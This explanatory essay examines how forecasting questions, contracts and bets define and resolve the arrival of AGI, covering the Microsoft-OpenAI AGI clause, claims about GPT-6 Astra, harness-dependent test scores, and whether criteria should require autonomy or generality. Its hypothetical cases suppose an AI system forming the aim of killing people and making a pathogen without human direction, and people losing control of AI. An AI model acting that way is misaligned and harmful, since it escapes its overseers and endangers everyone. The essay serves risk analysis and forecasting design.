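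Companies may also have no reason to run the tests, since they earn nothing by having a model play *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game from the 1980s, for 100 hours. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one person bet on "no" specifically because of that game and the requirement for a unified system. When the market opened, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025. By late 2025, the forecast on Anthony's question had moved to 17 October 2027.

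In a Turing test, a judge can identify a chatbot by asking for something its developer trained it to refuse. A human participant would have no such restriction. A developer could remove the restrictions for the test, but would need a reason to do so.

Critics also object to the model car requirement. Software that could do all office work would change the economy even if it were very bad at controlling a robot arm, but the question on general AI would stay open. That would be a false negative for someone who wants to know when desk jobs will disappear.

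A forecasting question that relies on a test, even a suitable one, also relies on somebody to administer it. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released* dates AGI to the release of the first system that scores above 95% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. Hendrycks's group or a credible third party must announce the score within six months of the release. The group's website had added no scores for 2026 models by August 2026, so a system capable of scoring 96% could go unscored. The market's threshold is also lower than the 100% that Hendrycks and colleagues require. A system with full marks in nine domains could pass with just over half marks in the tenth, which might be the ability to store new memories.

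Manifold's *AGI When?* avoids some of these problems by using a single test, a high-quality adversarial Turing test. A good judge can ask about anything, including subjects nobody thought of when the question opened, so the test does not become obsolete the way a particular exam does. But the result depends on the quality of the judges, and a system could fail because it types too fast or knows too much to pass as human.

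### Developers, committees and named judges

Accepting a developer's statement makes an independent test unnecessary, and the developer usually knows the system best. But the developer also has a commercial interest in making impressive claims. Metaculus requires the statement to be credible as well as confident, so someone other than the developer still has to decide whether to believe it.

Question writers can avoid this problem by asking only whether a company will claim to have AGI. A Metaculus question on whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release resolved no. In late 2025, forecasters gave a 1% chance that, by the end of the year, a major AI laboratory would claim to have developed AGI. These questions are fairly easy to settle, but they cover only companies' announcements, and a company could build AGI without saying so or claim to have built it when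 it hasn't.

A committee can judge cases that a list of criteria doesn't cover, but its verdict depends on who is on it. Suppose half of all AI experts think a certain system qualifies, and the author of a Metaculus question forms a committee with two experts picked at random, which decides by majority vote. If the author thinks the system qualifies, the committee will say yes unless both experts disagree, so the chance of a yes is 75%. If the author thinks it doesn't, both experts must outvote the author, and the chance is 25%. The author's opinion therefore changes the chance of a yes by 50 percentage points, even though the experts are chosen at random.

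The Manifold market on weak AGI by 2025 required "industry experts" to agree that it had arrived. One potential bettor refused to take part because they considered such experts biased. But excluding them would rule out many of the people who know most about the newest systems, because they work for the companies that built them. The market also did not specify which experts counted or how many had to agree.

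One question in a 2022 forecasting tournament depended on the judgement of one person, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is known for his work on superintelligence. A single judge avoids split votes and can consider evidence that nobody foresaw. But forecasters have to predict Bostrom's judgement as well as progress in AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a machine able to do all office work will arrive by 2050, and a 70% chance that Bostrom would call it AGI. If he would accept nothing else, her forecast should be 42%. If she knew his definition, she could forecast the machine without having to predict his judgement.

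A named judge may also decline to answer, change his mind or die. For dates late in the century, a question that relies on a philosopher already established in 2022 needs a successor judge or a rule for resolving it without him.

### Asking a panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and relied on a panel to judge whether AGI exists. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that it does. Assuming that they agree by then, the median expert expected the agreement by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

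These dates are easy to misread because they are conditional on AGI arriving this century. If an expert gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, in that case, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050, her overall probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. She would reach an overall probability of 50% only for a later date. The institute's medians come from separate answers by many people, so multiplying them gives only a rough idea of what the panel thinks.

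One unusual opinion is much less likely to decide the result in a panel of this kind than in a committee of three. But the condition depends on the panel agreeing that AI has met the definition. If AI met it in 2045 and half of the panel took five years to accept that, the forecast would resolve in 2050. The panel could also agree too early, perhaps because its members judged an impressive system only by the jobs they knew best.

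In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected general AI about 18 years sooner than the institute's experts expected AGI. The Metaculus medians were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI. At another point in 2026 they were 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030, so the dates can move by a year or two within a short time.

The difference in wording could explain all of that gap. A system might answer exam questions, solve programming problems, hold a conversation and build a model car without being able to conduct a lawsuit or manage a hospital as well as the best tenth of professionals. Wording and context can make an even larger difference, as in the AI Impacts surveys, where researchers put full automation of labour more than half a century after HLMI. Even on Metaculus, the forecasts for the two lists of tests were about four years apart in July.

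Some of the wording has the opposite effect, since the institute's definition excludes mainly physical occupations and Metaculus requires the model car task. The forecasters are also different people, who may disagree about the speed of progress. The institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Measuring how much of the gap comes from wording would require asking the same people both questions.

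### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

Forecasters mostly risk their reputations, but under a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, billions of dollars once depended on whether AGI had arrived. The contract's "AGI clause" would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology if OpenAI created AGI. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), the clause defined AGI much as OpenAI's charter does.

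*OpenAI has an AGI problem*, an article in *The Verge*, points out that OpenAI had reason to declare AGI as soon as possible, to regain control of its intellectual property. Microsoft had reason to make declaring it harder. The charter's definition left the companies plenty to argue about, including what counts as "most" work and how to value it.

They reportedly also adopted a more measurable condition. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a press report based on documents that OpenAI gave to investors. The report links AGI to systems that can generate the total profits to which investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, or about $100 billion.

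Accountants can measure profits, but profits depend on competition as well as on what a machine can do. If two companies built equally capable systems that could do every job, they might cut prices so far that neither ever earned $100 billion. A company with a monopoly on a narrow program for designing medicines could earn that much without anything resembling general intelligence. The phrase "capable of generating" might allow a judge to ignore competition, but the judge would then have to estimate profits in an imaginary market.

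Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI had reason to compromise because it needed Microsoft's approval to restructure as a for-profit company and could have lost as much as $10 billion if it had not finished by the end of the year.

The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies did not say who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Nadella made clear in a joint podcast that they had no shared definition. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that the companies with the most at stake were in effect still making the decision. An expert panel without a definition has to choose one, and that choice could determine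 the verdict. For example, a system that did 60% of economically valuable work better than people would be AGI under the charter but not under HLMI.

The new terms also made less depend on the panel's decision. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI. According to Lockwood's summary, its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. If the panel had verified AGI in 2029, Microsoft would have lost about a year of access to those methods, as well as its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology.

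The companies removed the clause in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) said the amended agreement offered "flexibility" and "certainty". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, however far the technology advances. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a capped share of revenue until 2030. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told a newspaper that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty" and no longer had to fear the clause.

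The agreement now uses fixed dates, including 2032, in place of AGI, so the expert panel seems to have nothing left to verify. The companies had other reasons to renegotiate, so the change doesn't prove that the AGI clause was unworkable. The Decoder reports that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon. But Microsoft clearly valued removing a condition that OpenAI might claim to have met.

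### Claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra just over four months after the clause disappeared. Brockman, who had said he personally thought "we're there", wrote that "we're now moving into the AGI era". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that he added "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". A forecasting question could not use that statement to fix a date, because the three models have different release dates and one did not yet exist.

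If the October 2025 terms had still applied, OpenAI would have had to decide whether it was making a formal declaration, and the panel might have had to judge it. But since April, neither man's remarks have been able to affect Microsoft's rights under the clause. The remarks also would not have settled the Metaculus question on general AI, which requires developers to state that a system could pass the four tests. According to The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*, OpenAI presented Astra as suitable for using computers, software engineering, cybersecurity and scientific work, but this does not establish that Astra can assemble a model Ferrari, as one of the tests requires.

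*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reported Huang's claim on 8 September. Huang cited four years of rapid progress by OpenAI and said the company had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell systems, with another 400,000 NVIDIA processors to come. The number of chips shows how much OpenAI spent on training but does not measure what the model can do. NVIDIA also benefits when companies believe that buying more chips leads to AGI.

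Huang had already made a looser claim in March. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* notes that he later called the term effectively meaningless. If the term means nothing, nobody can check whether AGI has arrived. Huang did not give a definition when he declared again that it had.

Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the announcement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He shared his own ten-point definition and said Astra met only one or two points. If these are the ten tasks he drew up with Brundage, Astra falls far short of the eight they agreed would be strong evidence. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) covered the reaction of Australian specialists, including the AI researcher Toby Walsh.

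Marcus's list is stricter than Brockman's impression, but it is one person's choice, and Marcus has long been sceptical of current AI. The AGI Society objects that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a threshold, and this objection does not depend on Marcus's list. Astra may meet some reasonable definition, such as the "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues, but showing this would require comparing Astra with skilled adults across most cognitive tasks.

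### Two scores for one model

Even a well-defined test can produce two answers, depending on the harness used to run the model. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, and people can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that on the day of the release Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

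A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It reports the state of the environment to the model, carries out the model's moves, and helps determine what information the model has at each step. The Standard harness works the same way for all companies' models. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features OpenAI designed to manage context, which is the text and other material a model can consult while it works.

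A model needs to keep track of context in a long task. Suppose it discovers that a red door opens only after the player has touched a blue tile. If the record of that discovery is no longer in its context fifty moves later, it may have to work out the rule again. Software that keeps a useful record could prevent this without changing the model.

*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (The Next Web, 2026) attributes the higher figure to the surrounding software. The comparison does show that the software made a large difference. But the model needs some harness to take the test, so it did not get 62.7% by itself either, and it chose the moves in both cases. A person who solves a long puzzle with a notebook has still solved it, though the result is weaker evidence of a good memory than if she had solved it without one.

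The relevant score depends on what counts as the system. The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with another company's model, because both models get the same help. The higher score fits a labour-substitution definition better, because an employer who wants to replace a worker can buy the model together with its software. The distinction also affects tests of memory, because software that stores and retrieves notes might make up for a model's inability to retain what it learns.

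A bet that Astra would score above 85% on ARC-AGI-3 would resolve no with one harness and yes with the other, even though the model was the same. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the test, while the ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March, the best model scored only 0.5%, so a criterion based on a high score could have gone from looking distant to being met in about six months, at least with OpenAI's software.

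The parties to such a bet could avoid the dispute by naming the harness in advance. They would also need to say whether its designers may see the test's environments beforehand, because designers who had seen them could write part of the solution into the harness themselves.

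## Whether resolution criteria should require autonomy or generality

The parties to a bet on AGI must decide which abilities to test, as well as which harness to use. A criterion can require generality (the ability to do many kinds of work), autonomy (the ability to act without people), both, or neither. Two forecasters who expect the same future can give different probabilities of AGI if they use different criteria.

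### Four options

Some resolution criteria require neither autonomy nor generality and depend only on AI's effects, on the grounds that effects are what most people care about. If a virus designed by an AI program has killed everyone, it hardly matters whether the program could do anything else. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI and the Future Fund's extinction clause both follow this reasoning. But a question based only on effects can resolve yes if a murderer uses AI to design the virus, and also if AI causes an economic boom in which people direct every machine. A government that learns only that the probability of a yes is 30% can't tell whether to improve laboratory security or retrain workers.

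A criterion that requires only generality stays closest to the term "artificial general intelligence", and a judge can apply it before a system has had any effect on the world. Morris and colleagues take this position, writing that AGI is "not necessarily synonymous with autonomy", and they would count a system that demonstrates the necessary abilities even if nobody deploys it. Requiring deployment would make the date of AGI depend partly on law, ethics and public opinion. The main objection is that generality is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be dangerous. Morris and colleagues expect the risks below their "Expert" level to come mostly from what people do with AI. They expect fears of human extinction to become most relevant at the two highest levels, so a question about "Competent" AGI could resolve yes long before a system reaches them.

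Resolution criteria could instead require only autonomy. Most dangerous technologies do nothing until somebody uses them, so an AI that can carry out a harmful project by itself is a new kind of problem, even if it can do nothing else. But many harmless machines also work by themselves. Keep the Future Human, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, puts a program that bids in auctions among the least worrying kinds of AI, because it is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. Criteria that also required the AI to perform difficult tasks would exclude the bidding program but might still count a driverless lorry as AGI.

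Aguirre himself requires both autonomy and generality. Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary* describes AGI as the intersection of high autonomy ("independence of action"), high generality and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. He chose this combination because it makes people effective and would allow AI to replace them wholesale. The Future of Life Institute, which published the essay, suggests "Autonomous General Intelligence" as a way to remember the idea and grades the risk of AI systems by the same three properties.

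The objection to requiring both autonomy and generality is that the criterion then misses every catastrophe caused by AI that lacks one of them. This is a bigger problem for a bet, which can only resolve yes or no, than for Aguirre, who wants to persuade governments to prevent AGI and can propose different rules for different systems. He wants the strictest legal liability for companies that build systems combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, and lighter rules for the rest. He can also make exceptions, and suggests that an expert virology system should probably face closer regulation even if it is narrow and passive.

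Even this definition leaves the meaning of autonomy partly unclear. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, Aguirre first defines full AGI without mentioning autonomy, as a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at the level of top experts, learn new skills and apply them in new fields. His table of terms adds "capable of autonomously performing", and he goes on to explain that full AGI would do everything "with no needed help or oversight". These phrases describe an ability to work unaided, but "independence of action" could also mean that the system chooses its own aims, which is a much stronger condition.

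### The argument for requiring autonomy

The main argument for including autonomy runs as follows:

1. People ask when AGI will arrive in order to learn about the risk of losing control of AI.
2. People can lose control of AI only if some system can act without their direction.
3. A criterion should require whatever that risk requires.
4. Therefore, a criterion for AGI should require a system that can act without human direction.

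The first premise fits the Future Fund's proposition about catastrophe "due to loss of control of AGI". It fits the fund's other two propositions less well, which concerned only when AGI would arrive, because an economist might want to know that date for reasons unrelated to control. The second premise is plausible for a single system, but in Critch's production web, people lose control of an economy even though no AI in it intends that outcome.

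A criterion can require that a system be able to work unaided, whether or not anyone uses that ability. This is the reply to the usual objection that people choose how much autonomy to give a system. Testers could give the system long projects in an isolated environment and see whether it finishes them without help. Morris and colleagues recommend isolated testing for dangerous abilities in general, so that nobody has to release a system to find out what it can do.

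This reply works for unaided execution but not for self-direction. A criterion for AGI can reasonably require the ability to work unaided, such as finishing a month's work alone. But whether a system will adopt an aim that nobody gave it depends on how it tends to behave, not just on what it can do. It might do so once in a million runs or only in unusual circumstances, so self-direction is easier to judge after an incident, when investigators can trace who asked for what.

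The third premise is the weakest. A warning is most useful before all the conditions for a disaster are in place, so a criterion that requires all of them may be met too late. Adding a condition also doesn't make the overall risk clearer. If there is a 50% chance of general AI and, given that, a 15% chance that people lose control of it with catastrophic results, the overall chance of such a catastrophe is 7.5%. If four-fifths of the general systems could work unaided, and people could lose control only of those, then requiring autonomy in the definition lowers the chance of AGI to 40% and raises the risk given AGI to 18.75%, but the overall chance is still 7.5%.

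### The argument for requiring generality

The corresponding argument for generality begins with tools:

1. A criterion for AGI should not count a powerful tool as AGI.
2. A tool that does only one thing can still transform the world or destroy it.
3. Without a requirement of generality, such a tool would count.
4. Therefore, a criterion for AGI should require generality.

The first premise is hard to reject, because a term that covered every powerful program would not be very useful. The second follows from cases already described, such as surveillance software used by a dictator. The third depends on what else the criterion requires. Requiring self-direction would also exclude the dictator's software, because he chooses whom to watch, but it would not exclude an automated laboratory that could only make viruses and formed the aim of killing people.

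The main objection to this argument is that a narrow autonomous system, such as that laboratory, could kill nearly everyone without counting as AGI. A forecaster who had promised to warn of catastrophic AI would then have failed, even if they were right that AGI had not been developed. A separate question about narrow autonomous systems would address this objection, provided that someone asks it and the answer affects the same decisions.

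### How the choice changes a forecast

Suppose again that there is a 50% chance of AI that can replace human labour and, given that, a 15% chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe, the figure Beckstead gave for AGI by 2070. Suppose also that in a further 3% of possible futures a person uses a narrow system to cause a catastrophe, and in another 3% a system too weak to replace human labour acts alone and causes one. None of these futures overlap. The table shows how the forecast changes when the definition of AGI expands to include the extra cases.

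| What counts as AGI | Chance of AGI | Chance of AGI and loss-of-control catastrophe | Risk given AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| labour-replacing AI only | 50% | 7.5% | 15% |
| also the narrow system that a person misuses | 53% | 7.5% | about 14% |
| also the weaker system that acts alone | 53% | 10.5% | about 20% |
| both additions | 56% | 10.5% | about 19% |

Counting the misuse cases as AGI makes AGI look safer, even though they all end in catastrophe. It raises the probability of AGI but not the probability of losing control of it, because a person is in control throughout. Counting the cases in which a weaker system acts alone raises both probabilities. The rows describe the same future and differ only in which cases count as AGI.

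The differences are larger when AGI is less likely, as it would be with an earlier deadline. If the chance of labour-replacing AI were 10% and the other figures stayed the same, counting the misuse cases would lower the risk given AGI from 15% to about 11.5%. Counting the weaker system that acts alone would raise it to about 34.6%, just below the 35% at which the fund offered $500,000.

People can also err by combining two numbers based on different definitions. For example, someone might multiply a 34.6% risk, from a forecaster who counts the weaker system as AGI, by a 10% chance of AGI, from one who doesn't. That gives about 3.5%, but the correct figure is 1.5% under the narrower definition and 4.5% under the broader one.

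### Six cases under five definitions

The table below applies five definitions to six cases. The verdicts depend on details, so the cases need some stipulations:

- The AI in both pathogen cases knows biology and can do little else.
- The mixed company transforms the economy, but its staff still do a tenth of its tasks, which its AI systems cannot take over.
- The narrow services can together do every job, including manual ones, for $25 an hour or less. Firms use them widely, and people set their aims.
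- The state uses narrow AI weapons to impose a permanent world dictatorship.
- The general system matches the best experts at every intellectual task and could finish long projects alone, but its owners allow it only to give advice. It hasn't yet changed the economy.

| Case | Future Fund, with Beckstead's reply | Karnofsky's transformative AI | OpenAI's charter | "Competent" AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Aguirre's full AGI |
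| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person uses AI to make a pathogen | no | depends on how much the AI contributed | no | no | no |
| AI forms the aim and makes the pathogen itself | probably | probably | no | no | no |
| People and many AI systems form a company | probably | yes | unclear | no | no |
| Narrow services cover all jobs | yes | yes | yes | unclear | no |
| A state directs AI weapons | probably not | yes | no | no | no |
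| A general system only gives advice | no | possibly | unclear | yes | probably |

The five definitions disagree about every case. Karnofsky's rejects none of them outright. Aguirre's accepts only the adviser, and only if "autonomously" is read as describing an ability. He would not count the narrow services, because his essay classifies combinations of systems under human oversight as "Tool AI", which he wants people to build instead of AGI.

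In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues don't make clear whether the services would count as AGI. Together, the services cover all cognitive work, but a fixed set may be unable to learn anything new, which Morris and colleagues expect general systems to do.

The adviser shows the main weakness of judging AI only by its effects. It would not count as AGI under the Future Fund's test, although it could take over most office work, or attempt something much worse, as soon as its owners allowed it to act. Whether it meets the charter's definition depends on whether "highly autonomous" describes what a system can do or what people let it do.

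### One question or several

These disagreements arise partly because people want one question to serve several purposes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes a framework for judging whether a definition of AGI is good enough to settle public claims that AGI has arrived. The framework rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria. The table gives the ratings for three definitions.

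| Criterion | OpenAI's charter | Levels of AGI | Ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent judges could agree on the result of a test | partial | partial | high |
| The definition requires breadth that nobody can adjust to suit a system | partial | high | high |
| It makes clear whether AGI needs autonomy | partial | high | partial |
| It specifies whom or what to compare the system with | partial | partial | high |
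| Results remain comparable over time | partial | partial | partial |

Under the framework, a definition of AGI need not require autonomy, but it must state its position on autonomy clearly enough for a judge to apply. "Levels of AGI" therefore scores high for treating autonomy as a separate matter. The charter requires autonomy but scores only partial because it gives no condition that anyone could check.

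A definition can meet the framework's breadth criterion in two ways. It can fix a wide range of domains before anyone sees a system's results, or it can require the system to handle conditions nobody prepared it for. A definition that lets the developer choose the tasks when making the claim would fail the criterion, however well the system performed.

The framework also includes an audit of who wrote a definition, who stands to gain from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rules. Aguilera Briones does not combine the results into a total, because a single score would hide the disagreements the framework is meant to expose. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would reach the same scores, so the framework is more useful as a checklist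 than as a ranking.

One argument for separate questions is that definitions of AGI serve different purposes. A contract or regulation needs a clear public verdict. A forecaster benefits from a criterion that follows a measurable trend, even if it would make a poor legal standard. Someone who wants to trigger protective measures needs an early signal, and may sensibly accept some false alarms to get one. A definition designed for one purpose can therefore serve another badly. If a company could lose its rights to a partner's technology because of a false alarm, it will want a stricter test than a government deciding whether to begin emergency planning.

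Safety researchers already ask separate questions about dangerous abilities. Research from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposes "tripwires", levels of particular abilities at which developers would have to take precautions. It also proposes "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run in principle. One such test checks whether a model can guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as the dangerous one. This could give warning of the human-directed pathogen before anyone died, whether or not the model was also good at unrelated work such as accountancy.

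A single question has advantages. A contract may need one trigger, and a small group of forecasters can give one question more thought than ten. The public is more likely to remember one number. But a single forecast that rises from 30% to 40% doesn't show which route to AGI has become more likely.

Readers also can't always calculate the probability of a combined criterion from the probabilities of its parts. Suppose forecasters give a 40% chance of a general system by 2035 and a 30% chance of an economic transformation by then. The chance of at least one is 40% if the transformation never happens without a general system, and 70% if the two never happen together. The chance of both is 30% in the first case and zero in the second. Anyone who asks about the two events separately should therefore also ask how likely they are to happen together.

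On balance, several separate questions are better for forecasts than a single one, as long as one of them covers autonomy and generality together. A contract that needs a single trigger can specify which answers to those questions would count.

### Sample criteria

The following five questions are one way to separate the issues. Each should have a deadline, and the parties should name the testers, panels and inquiries in advance.

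1. **Breadth.** An AI system completes at least 90% of 500 tasks, which independent testers draw at random from the non-physical tasks in a fixed edition of O\*NET. A set of systems also counts if they pass work to one another without human help. Experienced workers must judge each result at least as good as a median worker's, and the developer may not train the AI for the tasks after the draw.
2. **Unaided projects.** An AI system completes at least half of 50 projects without human help, in a field of its developer's choice. Each project would take a skilled person at least a month. Testers run the projects in an isolated environment, and the system counts even if its owners never let it work this way elsewhere.
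3. **Transformation.** World output grows by an average of at least 10% a year for five years, and most members of a panel of economists conclude that growth would have been less than half as fast without AI.
4. **Catastrophe that a person intended.** An event kills at least ten million people, and an inquiry finds that a person chose this aim and that AI did a substantial part of the work.
5. **Catastrophe that no person intended.** An event kills at least ten million people, and an inquiry finds that an AI system pursued this outcome although no person had chosen it.

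The questions about catastrophe use a threshold of ten million deaths so that there would be survivors to resolve them. The table applies all five questions to the six cases, assuming in the pathogen cases that enough people survive to hold an inquiry.

| Case | Breadth | Unaided projects | Transformation | Catastrophe a person intended | Catastrophe no person intended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
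| A person uses AI to make a pathogen | no | no | no | yes, if the AI did enough | no |
| AI forms the aim and makes the pathogen itself | no | probably | no | no | yes |
| People and many AI systems form a company | no | no | yes, if growth lasts | no | no |
| Narrow services cover all jobs | yes, if they can pass work on | probably | yes, if growth lasts | no | no |
| A state directs AI weapons | no | no | no | only if enough people die | no |
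| A general system only gives advice | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The answers distinguish the adviser from the mixed company, and the murderer's pathogen from the AI's. A forecaster who shares Aguirre's view can look for a single system that passes both the breadth test and the project test, though Aguirre's own standard, top experts, is higher. A general model that cannot finish projects and a robot that can do only laboratory work are not together one AGI. Someone who cares only about effects can ignore both tests and look at the other three questions.

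The cases also show gaps in the criteria. If the state's weapons frightened everyone into surrender, the dictatorship could be permanent without ten million deaths, and all five answers would be no. Covering that case would require another question about political control, which would be hard to write. All five answers would also be no if a narrow program made an error that led to a deadly medicine, since nobody would have intended the deaths. All of the thresholds are also arbitrary. For example, a system that completes 89% of the tasks differs very little from one that completes 90%.

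The breadth test looks practical, since Mertens and colleagues have already collected similar evaluations on a large scale. The project test would be much more expensive, because testers would have to write 50 projects that each take a person a month, and then judge the results. It might also be too easy in a field where computers can check their own work, such as mathematics. The parties could limit this by listing the permitted fields, but this would exclude some narrow systems that can act alone.

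Separate questions also avoid the problem with conditional risk. In the earlier example, AI can replace human labour in half of the possible futures. A forecaster would report a 15% chance that people lose control of AI with catastrophic results in those futures, and a 6% chance in the rest, since 3% of all futures is 6% of half of them. The overall chance is the average of the two, 10.5%, and nobody has to decide whether the weaker system was AGI.
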